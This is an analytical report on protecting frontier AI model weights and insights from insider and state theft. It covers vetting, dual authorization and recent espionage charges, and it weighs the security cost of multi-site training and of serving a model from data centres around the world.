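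It also treats betrayal as random, whereas an intelligence service chooses whom to approach. RAND asked specialists how likely an attacker of each class was to succeed against an arbitrary target. For top-priority state operations (OC5), the specialists put the chance at more than 80% each for bribery, extortion and placing an agent among job applicants. For routine state operations (OC4), they estimated 60–80% for bribery and extortion and 40–60% for placing an agent. These are rough averages of opinion and do not describe a developer with SL5 defenses. But they suggest that a state would probably find someone willing or forced to help it among 2,000 people, and that a developer cannot assume it would fail to find someone among 50.

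Recruiting insiders is easier than many people assume, according to RAND, because recruiters do not have to say whom they work for. They can invent an employer and a purpose that suit an employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help a supposed campaign to slow it down. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for more than a decade, was open to recruitment because she opposed US policy in Central America. A recruiter can also ask for something small, such as a single file, then threaten to expose the employee unless they keep helping.

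A developer can watch for such approaches more easily if few people have access to the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access, which means 100 screenings a year for 50 people and 4,000 for 2,000. At SL4, it recommends a program like the one the US military uses to check the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

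### Separating staff size from exposure

A developer can have a large staff and still give only a few of them access to the weights. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two functions. One accepts text in numerical form and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other accepts a measure of the error in that output and returns how the input would have to change to reduce it. Neither returns the weights, but the security team must still check that nobody can reconstruct them from many results. For that check, the team has to study only two functions instead of every program a researcher might write.

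Signed code moves trust from the people who run a program to those who approve it. In a Weight Enclave, a researcher cannot run a program that copies the weights without deceiving or corrupting the approvers. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve each change to sensitive code and warns developers to close any shortcut around this rule. At SL4, it adds a delay, such as 24 hours, before a change to the interface takes effect, so that a thief who takes over several employees' computers overnight cannot get a change approved and running before anyone notices.

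Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could get around approval by combining operations that are each permitted on their own to extract data, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Dual authorization means that nobody can carry out a sensitive operation alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it without the other. If a theft takes two corrupt people, the chance that there are at least two among n is:

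1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

The table again assumes a 0.1% yearly risk for each person.

| People with access | Chance of theft if one corrupt person is enough | Chance of theft if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 59.4% |

Dual authorization reduces the risk by a factor of about 40 if 50 people have access, but by less than a third if 2,000 do, because at least two of the 2,000 are probably corrupt. It therefore works best when the number of people with access is already small, which supports the specialists who wanted to cut that number sharply.

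The calculation overstates the risk by assuming that any two corrupt people will find each other and get the chance to act together. A developer can make this harder by rotating the pairs, as the US government guidance behind the draft recommends. But the calculation also treats the two people as independent, which understates the risk because a state that places two agents in the same company can coordinate them.

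### Five tiers of vetting

Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure. At SenL-1, staff pass baseline checks and sign a standard confidentiality agreement. At the two highest levels, the developer interviews employees and their references and verifies what they say. Monitoring increases from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to intensive monitoring of what SenL-5 staff do on restricted systems. SenL-5 staff, called custodians in the draft, also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Every dual authorization involving the weights must include at least one custodian.

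Custodians must also always be present in pairs in a Red Zone, and they escort everyone else, even SenL-4 staff. Each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow a colleague in, and everyone has to prove their identity in more than one way so that nobody can use a borrowed badge.

These rules could make the highest tier much larger than the group that handles weights. Even a distant office where researchers only query a model must be a Red Zone, so the rules, read literally, require each researcher there to have either the highest clearance or a constant escort. If 500 researchers work this way and one custodian can watch ten of them, the developer needs 50 custodians on duty just as escorts. If it clears all 500 instead, most of its custodians will have no technical means of reading the weights. A future version could avoid this by setting a lower clearance for rooms where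 staff can only query a model.

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt it is strong enough. One of their main open questions is whether a private company can vet staff well enough for SL5. A company can interview an applicant's former colleagues, but it normally cannot search intelligence files for the applicant's foreign contacts. If private vetting is inadequate, developers might need classified contracts, arrangements to receive information from the government, or a new law.

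Government vetting would not remove the need for the other controls. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all had clearances when they leaked secrets. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because vetting is limited, and the argument applies to government vetting too.

### The cost to research

Researchers who test how a model answers questions lose little by working through a text interface, but those who study its internal workings may want to inspect different weights every few minutes, with a new script each time. In a Weight Enclave, each script needs testing and a signature. If approval took one working day, trying 20 versions of a script would take four weeks instead of perhaps an afternoon.

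An isolated room gives engineers more freedom. However, RAND notes that it costs more and is harder to extend to many people, and that checking that nobody is carrying a hidden device may become harder over time.

Developers can reduce the delay by moving early work outside the enclave. The draft lets researchers run quick experiments there, using code that has not had full human review. They could also develop a script on a small model that needs no special protection and submit only the finished version to run on the sensitive model. This works less well when the behavior they want to study appears only in the largest models.

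### Secrets in people's heads

These controls work for weights because nobody can memorize 1.6 terabytes of data or pass it on in conversation. A new training method, however, may fit in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights exist in code, documents, messages and the memories of researchers and executives, so a developer cannot confine them to one building.

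Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for insights to leak. The people they consulted rated spying through human contacts and exploiting other weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, RAND's specialists had given amateurs at most a 20% chance of obtaining weights through bribery. A researcher can also accidentally give away an insight in a conference talk or a chat with a friend.

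Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for insights, parallel to the levels for weights. Their main principle is to divide information into compartments. Suppose 200 engineers know all four parts of a new training method. If the developer instead divides them into four groups of 50 and tells each group only one part, a spy in any group learns a quarter of the method. The developer still has to trust the few people who put the parts together, and it loses ideas the engineers might have had if they had seen the whole method.

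To protect its insights at the two highest levels, a developer may need shielded facilities with separate compartments, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to interfere with productivity more than protecting weights does, because they affect ordinary conversations and documents. A developer could reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a much lower one for its insights, although a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods that produced them.

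Secrecy can also make it harder for staff to raise concerns. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers over alleged breaches of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed the circumstances and warned that the dismissals could affect employees' ability to discuss AI safety.

### The OpenAI case and other recent charges

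Two US criminal cases involve alleged attempts by employees to obtain a company's AI knowledge rather than its weights. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) covers one of them, against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of taking files on the company's AI technology while secretly working for two Chinese companies. He allegedly copied the material into a notes application, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. According to the charges, another employee scanned Ding's badge at Google's headquarters to make him appear to be there while he was in China.

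The other case began at OpenAI on September 30, 2026. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team searching for surveillance equipment found a recording device in a conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an engineer on OpenAI's product team on October 9, and the company fired him the same day. Prosecutors allege that security cameras recorded him near the room about a dozen times, although he wasn't authorized to use the room. They also say investigators found a similar device in his bag.

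The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and that the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. This is narrower than the espionage described in a November 2026 overview by the Albanian news site Albeu. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* says the allegations do not establish that the device recorded anything or sent it outside the company. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

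Giving fewer people access to the weights would not have kept a microphone out of that room. Frequent searches might limit the damage. OpenAI's team found the device about two days after it was apparently installed, but with the monthly sweeps that RAND suggests for data centers at SL3, it could have gone unnoticed for weeks.

Claims of wider infiltration have less support. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* mentions a former AI researcher who suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese spies were working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Albeu also reports that US prosecutors charged a Russian national accused of trying to watch employees of Palantir, a software company that supplies Ukraine.

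### Foreign nationals

A developer could reserve its most sensitive work for US citizens, which would have excluded both Ding, a Chinese national, and the OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. A looser rule, like the one for companies that build SCIFs, would have admitted the engineer, who had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to The AZB. But a citizenship rule would also exclude many loyal researchers and do nothing about citizens who spy. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI considers the most damaging spy in its history, was an FBI agent who said he spied for money.

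Foreign ties matter most where a government can threaten someone's relatives. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy for it by threatening to kill their families. A researcher with parents in a hostile state could face similar pressure, regardless of their citizenship or loyalty. At SL5, RAND recommends guards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, partly to make extortion harder. A developer could provide this much more easily for 50 people than for 2,000.

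## Does training across several data centers put more copies at risk?

Training a model at several data centers adds only a handful of copies of the weights to the hundreds or thousands that a large run already needs. But it puts complete copies inside more security perimeters, and the sites have to keep exchanging updates about as large as the weights. These exchanges conflict with top-level security more than the extra copies do, because the draft SL5 standard relies on letting very little data leave any place that holds the weights.

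### Why developers use several sites

The main reason to train across several data centers is to get enough electricity. The first Colossus data center in Memphis drew 350 megawatts when Epoch AI published *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which cites a projection that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Few places in the United States could supply that much to one customer. Utilities took more than 55 months to process requests to connect over 200 megawatts, and they hesitate to build power lines for an AI company that might go bankrupt. Smaller amounts are easier to find. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they cut their use for 22 hours a year.

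Chips are also spread out. Douillard (2026) points out in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind blog post, that new generations do not reach every data center at the same time. A developer that can combine old and new chips from distant places in one run need not wait until it has enough new ones on one campus.

Developers publish few details of their training runs, but several have used more than one site. Google trained Gemini at multiple sites, with one replica on each group of 4,096 chips, according to the online notes *multicluster training*. Epoch AI says that Google split the later Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of training across many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as an example of training at one. The chipmaker Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000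 kilometers apart. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft is connecting its sites with dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together almost in real time.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power for one. Long network links can fail, each location needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI also expects most sites to stay below about a gigawatt and companies to combine several sites for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

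### How a training run places weights on chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it up. Tensor parallelism divides each of the model's tables among several chips. If 16 chips share a table, each multiplies the input by its own sixteenth, and the chips then combine their results. They do this for every layer, so they need very fast links and normally sit close together.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers among groups of chips. The group with the first layers processes a piece of text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next layers. After the last group produces a prediction, information about the error travels through the groups in reverse order.

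Data parallelism trains several complete copies of the model, each on different text. Each copy calculates a gradient, which contains one number per weight for how to change it to reduce that copy's error. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical.

Large runs combine these methods. If a developer divides the example model's layers into 16 groups and splits each table among 16 chips, a replica occupies 256 chips, each holding 6.25 gigabytes of weights. The chips also store working data for each weight, such as a more precise version and running averages of past gradients. If this takes another 12 bytes per weight, the replica needs 20.8 terabytes in all, or 81 gigabytes per chip. A thief needs only the 1.6 terabytes of weights to run the model.

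Developers normally use data parallelism between sites because the replicas have to communicate only once per step. Each site therefore holds at least one complete copy of the weights. If a developer used pipeline parallelism between sites instead, each site would hold only some of the layers. That could itself help protect the weights, but activations would have to cross the long-distance links constantly.

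### Counting the copies

Suppose four campuses each contribute a building with 50,000 chips to train the example model. At 256 chips per replica, each building holds 195 replicas, so the run uses 780.

The developer also saves checkpoints so that a failure does not destroy weeks of work. If it keeps one a day for 100 days and stores each at two campuses, it has 200 more copies. Including all their working data, these copies take up about 4.2 petabytes.

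Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, creates more copies of the weights. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Separate machines often generate the attempts, and the developer must update their weights as the model improves. If 20,000 chips generate attempts in groups of 16, with one copy per group, they hold 1,250 copies, all of which the developer replaces at each update.

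Finally, the sites may need copies for exchanging updates. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which each independently training group of AI chips keeps a copy in the memory of the ordinary processors beside them. A coordinating program keeps one more, also on ordinary processors. With one group at each campus, there would be five of these copies.

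| Type of copy | Location | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training replicas | Memory of AI chips | 780 |
| Replicas that generate attempts | Memory of AI chips | 1,250 |
| Checkpoints and their backups | Storage at two campuses | 200 |
| Copies for exchanging updates | Memory of ordinary processors | 5 |

A single campus with the same number of chips would need everything in this table except the last five copies, so spreading the run over four campuses increases the total by about 0.2%. However, a thief can choose among four perimeters. If each site has the 2% yearly risk assumed earlier and breaches are independent, the yearly chance of losing a copy rises from 2% with one site to 7.8% with four and 37% with 23.

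The risk is lower if the extra sites hold the weights only for a limited time. Over a 100-day run, the same yearly risk comes to 0.6% for one site and 12% for 23 sites. The weights are also worth little in the first days of training, so a thief gains most by copying them near the end. A developer can therefore remove much of the added risk by deleting the copies at the extra sites as soon as the run ends. It would have to find every copy, including those in checkpoint storage and in the memory of ordinary processors, which the security features of AI chips do not protect by themselves.

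### Exchanging updates at every step

In synchronous training, every replica waits for the averaged gradient before it starts the next step. Epoch AI examined whether this could work over long distances, using a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run. Its scenario has 23 data centers near gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. (The article's subtitle mentions a dozen sites, but its list and calculations use 23.) The sites would train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days.

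The main figures are consistent. The spare capacity listed for the 23 plants adds up to 10.03 gigawatts, although Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could spare that much. The run would process 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or 1.8 million steps of about 4.75 seconds each. At each step, the sites exchange a gradient of 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or 1.15 petabits. Sending it at six petabits per second takes 192 milliseconds, and the signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Together these take 4.5% of each step, within Epoch AI's target of 5%.

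Each of these links would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. The estimate does not include encryption equipment.

The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, but DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained with batches of at most 63 million. With batches that small, each step of the hypothetical run would take only 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would last about 80% as long as the computation. The developer would need much faster links or a method that communicates less often.

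### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. All sites start from the same weights. Each then trains its own replica for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others, and compares its new weights with the ones it started from. For M sites, the average change is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θₘ − θ₀)

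Here θ₀ stands for the shared weights at the last exchange and θₘ for the current weights at site m. The shared weights then move in the direction of the average change, with some momentum from earlier exchanges, and every site continues training from the result. Exchanging updates every 24 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 24.

Basic DiLoCo sends the whole update at once, so it needs a fast link for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them one after another while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, also lets sites train without waiting for one another, because its coordinating program combines updates from whichever sites are ready. A site that has failed can catch up later. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight independent groups spent 88%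 of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when it could continue without the failed machines.

In simulations with eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training, according to Douillard. Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo had an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights in four US regions over links of two to five gigabits per second.

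The quality results come from models much smaller than the example model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of up to nine billion weights with each method and found similar performance. After further training, their five-billion-weight DiLoCo model did worse than the conventionally trained one on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but better on a math test (35.4 against 23.8). They also report that DiLoCo compares better with conventional training as models grow. If that trend continues, quality will not be the obstacle at frontier scale, but the example model is more than 170 times as large as the largest model they compared.

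Other groups have trained larger models with even less communication. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, with results broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, FlexDeMo, trains much faster than full gradient exchange with similar accuracy. Another variant, DiLoCoX, was tested on a model with 107 billion weights over simulated links of one gigabit per second. But the run lasted only 4,000 steps, according to 0G, a company that promotes decentralized AI, so it is better evidence of speed than of the quality of a finished model.

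Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year. Even so, Epoch AI thinks decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for frontier models this decade. That limit on computing power does not apply to a large company that connects its own campuses.

### The conflict with outbound limits

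These methods make training possible over ordinary commercial links, but an outbound limit is far lower than the capacity of such a link. The cap is S/T, the size of the weights divided by the minimum time for a theft. If each site sends an update of U bytes every t seconds, its average rate is U/t. The rate therefore exceeds the cap by a factor of:

(U/S) × (T/t)

An uncompressed update contains one number for each weight. At one byte per number, it is as large as the example model, so U/S is 1. With the 16-bit numbers that Epoch AI assumes, U/S would be 2. A site that sends one update a day needs an average of 18.5 megabytes per second. That is 365 times the 51 kilobytes per second at which stealing the model would take a year. A larger model does not lower this ratio, because its updates grow along with its weights.

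One exchange a day is also much less frequent than in Google's experiments, which exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps. The table is based on five-second steps, about as long as those in Epoch AI's run. The compressed updates are 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones, as reported for Covenant-72B.

| Exchange of updates for the example model | Average outgoing rate | Multiple of the one-year cap |
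|---|---|---|
| Every step | 320 gigabytes per second | 6.3 million |
| Every 24 steps | 13 gigabytes per second | 263,000 |
| Every 24 steps, compressed | 91 megabytes per second | 1,800 |
| Once a day | 18.5 megabytes per second | 365 |
| Once a day, compressed | 127 kilobytes per second | 2.5 |

### Compressing the updates

A site can compress an update by sending only the most important changes, in rounded form. The site saves what it left out and adds it to the next update, so the error does not build up. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites the 146-fold compression in Covenant-72B and calls the loss of quality negligible.

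With the same compression, a daily update for the example model would be about 11 gigabytes. The developer could exchange updates every two and a half days to stay within the one-year cap, or raise the cap to allow daily exchanges. With the higher cap, a thief using the link's full capacity would need 146 days to copy the model, so a 100-day run would end before the copy was complete. But with RAND's safety margin of a tenth of the file, the thief could take a useful part in 15 days.

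Compression would solve the problem only if replicas could also train separately for a day or more. At five seconds per step, a day is 17,280 steps, or 720 times the interval in Google's experiments. The replicas would probably drift much further apart in that time, and an average of very different replicas can be worse than any of them. The experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo do not show whether the method would work when replicas train separately for that long.

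Small updates can also reveal a large model. Someone who has the starting weights and a record of every shared update can repeat the developer's calculations to get the finished weights. The starting weights may be easy to get, for example if the developer continues from an older model that has already leaked. A limit on outbound traffic is meant to keep that traffic too small to contain the model, but training updates that fit under the limit can still be enough to reconstruct it.

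### Encrypting the links

If training traffic is too heavy for an outbound limit, a developer has to rely on encryption to protect it. Guo and Tomlinson warn in their July 2026 NIST draft that connecting data centers exposes their internal networks to public infrastructure. An attacker could intercept the traffic or secretly insert equipment between two sites to read and alter it. The draft recommends general protections, such as verifying every user and device, but none specifically for links between data centers.

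Intercepted training traffic can be as valuable as a stolen drive. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites send fragments of the weights themselves to a coordinating program, which sends updated fragments back. All the weights cross the link every 24 steps, or every two minutes at five seconds per step. An eavesdropper who could decrypt the traffic would need to record only one cycle near the end of training.

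Thiergart and colleagues require the paired encryptors on links between facilities in the wider SL5 Network to use cryptographic modules certified to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. The National Security Agency certifies devices to stricter requirements, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against a top state attacker.

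The draft bans direct links between Weight Enclaves, even with paired encryptors. It relies on limited bandwidth as the last barrier when other defenses fail, and a link fast enough for training would remove that barrier. An attacker who had defeated the encryption could copy the example model in 43 minutes at five gigabits per second, or in two milliseconds at the six petabits per second in Epoch AI's design.

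A reasonable argument for allowing such links is that both enclaves already hold the weights, so data passing between them stays in protected space. A thief would still have to break the encryption or get the data out at the other end, where the normal outbound limit could apply to all other traffic. US agencies also trust encryptors to protect top-secret information over long distances. But an intruder in one enclave could use the link to attack the other, and a flaw in the encryption could expose the whole model rather than a few messages. Thiergart and colleagues still list the security of these links as an open question.

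Low-communication training would make encryption much more practical. If one encryptor could handle an 800-gigabit channel, each six-petabit link in Epoch AI's ring would need 7,500 channels. With two encryptors at each end of every channel, the 23 links would require 690,000 devices. Exchanging the example model every 24 steps without compression would take an average of 107 gigabits per second, which one channel with four encryptors could carry.

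Encryptors can also interrupt training. An encryptor that fails closed blocks all traffic when it breaks down. Synchronous training would then stop until staff repaired the link, but with Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites could continue. The draft does not yet specify how to provide backup encryptors.

Encryption does not protect the model from an intruder who controls one of the sites. Since the sites combine their updates, a harmful update from one site can affect every copy. This problem was extreme for Covenant-72B because anyone could join the training run, so its developers used a system called Gauntlet to check contributions. A company could also check updates from its own sites before combining them, though a skilled saboteur would try to make harmful updates look normal.

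### Sending the updates on drives

The draft's alternative to a direct link is an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a model could be trained at several sites by shipping gradients daily during reinforcement learning.

An uncompressed update for the example model fits on a two-terabyte drive, so capacity is not a problem. If three campuses each send a drive to a fourth every day and receive one back, couriers make 600 deliveries in 100 days. If, for illustration, a thief has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the drive in each delivery, the chance of losing at least one is 5.8%. A stolen drive is useless without its key, so the developer has to keep the keys away from the couriers and anyone else who handles the drives.

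The delay is more serious. If a complete exchange takes 12 hours of a daily cycle and the chips wait for it, they are idle half the time. If the chips keep working, each site receives changes based on weights that are thousands of steps old. Decoupled DiLoCo allows a delay of only two steps in its experiments. Drives therefore look unsuitable for pretraining without a new method that tolerates much longer delays.

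Reinforcement learning may be a better fit, because the machines that generate attempts do not have to exchange gradients. One campus could update the model and ship the new weights to the others each day, and they could send back their attempts. If another campus used 50,000 chips, each producing 100 tokens per second at four bytes per token, its attempts would amount to 20 megabytes per second. That is about 400 times the one-year cap, but a day's output of 1.7 terabytes fits on one drive. The campus could reduce this by scoring the attempts itself and sending only the useful ones.

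The main disadvantage is that each attempt comes from a version of the model that is at least a day old. This may matter little if the model changes slowly, but the training campus could train the model on mistakes it no longer makes. Every campus that generates attempts would also hold complete copies of the model and need the full protection of the draft standard.

### What one campus can train

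A developer that follows the draft as written would therefore pretrain on one campus, if the rules allow a single enclave to cover all the buildings there. Epoch AI's figures suggest that one campus could still train very large models. Its hypothetical 10-gigawatt run uses about 100 times as much computation as Grok 4's, the largest training run known when the article appeared. With the same chips and the same 100 days, a one-gigawatt campus could complete a run about ten times the size of Grok 4's.

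The largest campuses have already passed one gigawatt, but none is known to meet the draft standard. A developer with only a 100-megawatt secure building could match Grok 4's training computation in the same time, while a competitor with ten connected one-gigawatt campuses could use 100 times as much. The rule against links between enclaves would then hold the developer back far more than the extra encryption or couriers would, giving the developer a strong incentive to train outside the secure building.

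## Can a model serve the world from a few sites?

A handful of sites could answer text requests from all over the world, because the delay across an ocean is tiny compared with the time a model takes to write a long answer. Developers use more sites mainly because no single campus has enough power and because some customers insist that their data be processed in a particular region. The answers pose a harder security problem, because a large public service sends out so much text that any limit on outgoing data high enough to let the answers through would also let an attacker send out the whole model within days.

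### Where leading models run

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's services ran on servers with a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, according to LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter*. Microsoft had once been the only host, but by then all the largest cloud companies hosted some of the servers. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data residency* says that, by default, a request may run in any region with available capacity. It also lists two services that the cloud company operates itself, Amazon's Bedrock and one of Google's, so the security of the weights there presumably depends partly on that company's staff.

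Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). But OpenAI guarantees some business customers that its models will process their data in Europe or the United Arab Emirates, so it must have copies of those models there.

Other copies run on systems the developer cannot reach over the internet. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, and Google offers its Gemini models on equipment customers can run in their own data centers without an outside connection. Each such system needs a complete copy of the weights, even if it has few users.

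### Power, chips and outages

No known campus has enough power for 1.9 gigawatts of servers. The largest, Colossus 2, has 1.246 gigawatts for computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI has since contracted for 10 gigawatts in the United States. Supplying that much would take five campuses even if each were as large as Microsoft's Fairwater should be in 2028, at 2.263 gigawatts. Some of this capacity is presumably for training and for less sensitive models, so not every campus would need the most valuable weights.

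A power shortage at home could push developers abroad. In the United States, projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, and new AI campuses can wait years, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Local opposition is also growing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some US counties have halted data center construction and some states are considering a ban. But it also says the United States is among the fastest countries at supplying power to new sites.

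OpenAI's recent choices suggest that a developer can still find a lot of capacity at home. While it was signing contracts for those 10 gigawatts, it paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that Microsoft is leasing 30,000 chips at the Norwegian site and that Google is taking over a data center in London. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so some of the chips in Norway may still end up running them.

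Reliability requires more than one site, but not many more. A site that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If two such sites fail independently and each can handle all the traffic, both are down at once for only about half a minute a year.

### Delay across an ocean

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. London is about 6,000 kilometers from the data centers of northern Virginia, so a request and the start of its answer spend at least 60 milliseconds in transit. From Singapore, about 15,500 kilometers away, the minimum is 155 milliseconds. Actual times are longer because cables don't follow the shortest route and network equipment adds some delay.

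A model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer. The user can start reading as soon as the first words arrive, so the network crossing delays the answer only once. The table adds Singapore's 155-millisecond delay to the model's assumed working time for four uses.

| Use | Time the model needs | Delay added by distance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of 1,000 tokens | 20 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 0.8% |
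| Agent that calls the model 200 times, at 5 seconds per call | 1,000 seconds | 31 seconds | 3% |
| Start of a reply in a spoken conversation | 0.3 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 52% |
| Code suggestion while a programmer types | 0.2 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 78% |

Distance from users matters for speech, live translation, code completion and control of machines. These uses also favor small models, which respond faster. A developer could place small, less sensitive models near users and keep its largest model at a few distant sites.

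A relay near the user can also shorten the delay, and it needs no copy of the model because it handles only text. Opening a secure connection usually takes two round trips before the first request can go out. If the user connects to a relay that keeps a permanent link to the distant site, only the request itself has to cross the ocean.

Brookings gives lower bandwidth costs as another reason to run models near their users. The savings are small for text. A million tokens per second, at four bytes each, is 32 megabits per second, which an ordinary home broadband line can carry. Video and images take far more bandwidth, so the argument is stronger for models that produce them.

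### Where the data must stay

Many companies and public bodies have data residency rules, which limit where their data may go. If a rule covers only storage, the provider does not have to move any weights. It can store a customer's files and conversations in one country and send each request to a model in another.

OpenAI lets customers keep stored data in more regions than it guarantees for inference. It began offering storage in Europe in February 2025 and had added nine more countries by late October, according to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reports that the company then guaranteed the location of inference only in the United States. It extended the guarantee to Europe in January 2026. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* now lists ten regions for storage but three for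 inference: the United States, Europe and the UAE. Even under the inference guarantee, processing that does not need AI chips, such as extracting text from a PDF, may happen elsewhere.

Some customers also want all their requests processed in a single region. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* describes an organization headquartered in the United States whose compliance team insisted that Claude process its engineers' requests entirely within Amazon's London region. Such a demand can be stricter than the law requires. The European Union's data protection regulation, for example, restricts transfers of personal data to other countries but allows them under certain conditions.

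Providers set prices that encourage customers to be flexible about where their requests run. Amazon lets customers keep requests in one region, keep them in a wider area such as Europe, or let them run anywhere. It recommends the last option to customers who want low costs and have no rules about where their data must stay, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep inference for recent models in the United States. The surcharge may not match Anthropic's costs, but it suggests that being able to use spare chips anywhere has some value.

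Data residency could multiply the number of sites with sensitive weights. A developer offering local inference in the same three regions as OpenAI needs at least three sites, or six with a backup in each region. If all ten storage regions required local inference, it would need 10 or 20. If each site has the 2% yearly risk used earlier and breaches are independent, the yearly chance of losing a copy would rise from 5.9% with three sites to 33.2% with 20. A developer can avoid some of this added risk by offering local inference only for less sensitive models.

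### One site can hold a thousand replicas

A 72-chip rack with 192 gigabytes of memory per chip has 13.8 terabytes of memory. If it holds one replica of the example model, 12.2 terabytes are left for the requests that replica is processing. At one replica per rack, 100,000 chips hold about 1,389 replicas. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) cites an estimate that New Carlisle has the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors, enough for about 6,500 replicas at the same ratio.

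A site of this size could serve a large number of people. Suppose that each chip produces 100 tokens per second. Then 10,000 chips, in 139 racks, would produce a million tokens per second, enough for 86 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day, and 100,000 chips could produce ten times as much. AI agents that work for hours use many more tokens than people who ask occasional questions, so demand could still outgrow the site.

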